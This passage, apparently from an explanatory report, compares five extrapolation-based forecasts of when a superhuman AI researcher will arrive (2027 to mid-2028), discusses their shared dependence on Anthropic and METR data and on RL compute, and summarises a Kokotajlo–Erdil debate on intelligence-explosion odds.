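| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |
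| Extending Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The five results aren't independent confirmations of one another. They draw heavily on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it, so an error there would affect most of them. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes further automation. When Lifland and colleagues also required it to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May, its date moved later, because that implied slower growth in AI's research ability. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions.

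None of the five methods separates RL compute from the other sources of progress. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from a late expansion of RL, the forecasts treat a gain that may soon run out as the start of an acceleration. A forecaster who looked only at the slope and cost of RL would miss what now drives progress if METR is right.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a 27 November discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who had estimated DeepSeek-R1's RL compute for Epoch AI's newsletter. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

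Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities do not differ hugely, and that either is high enough that serious planning is needed. They differ more sharply on 2027, for which Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
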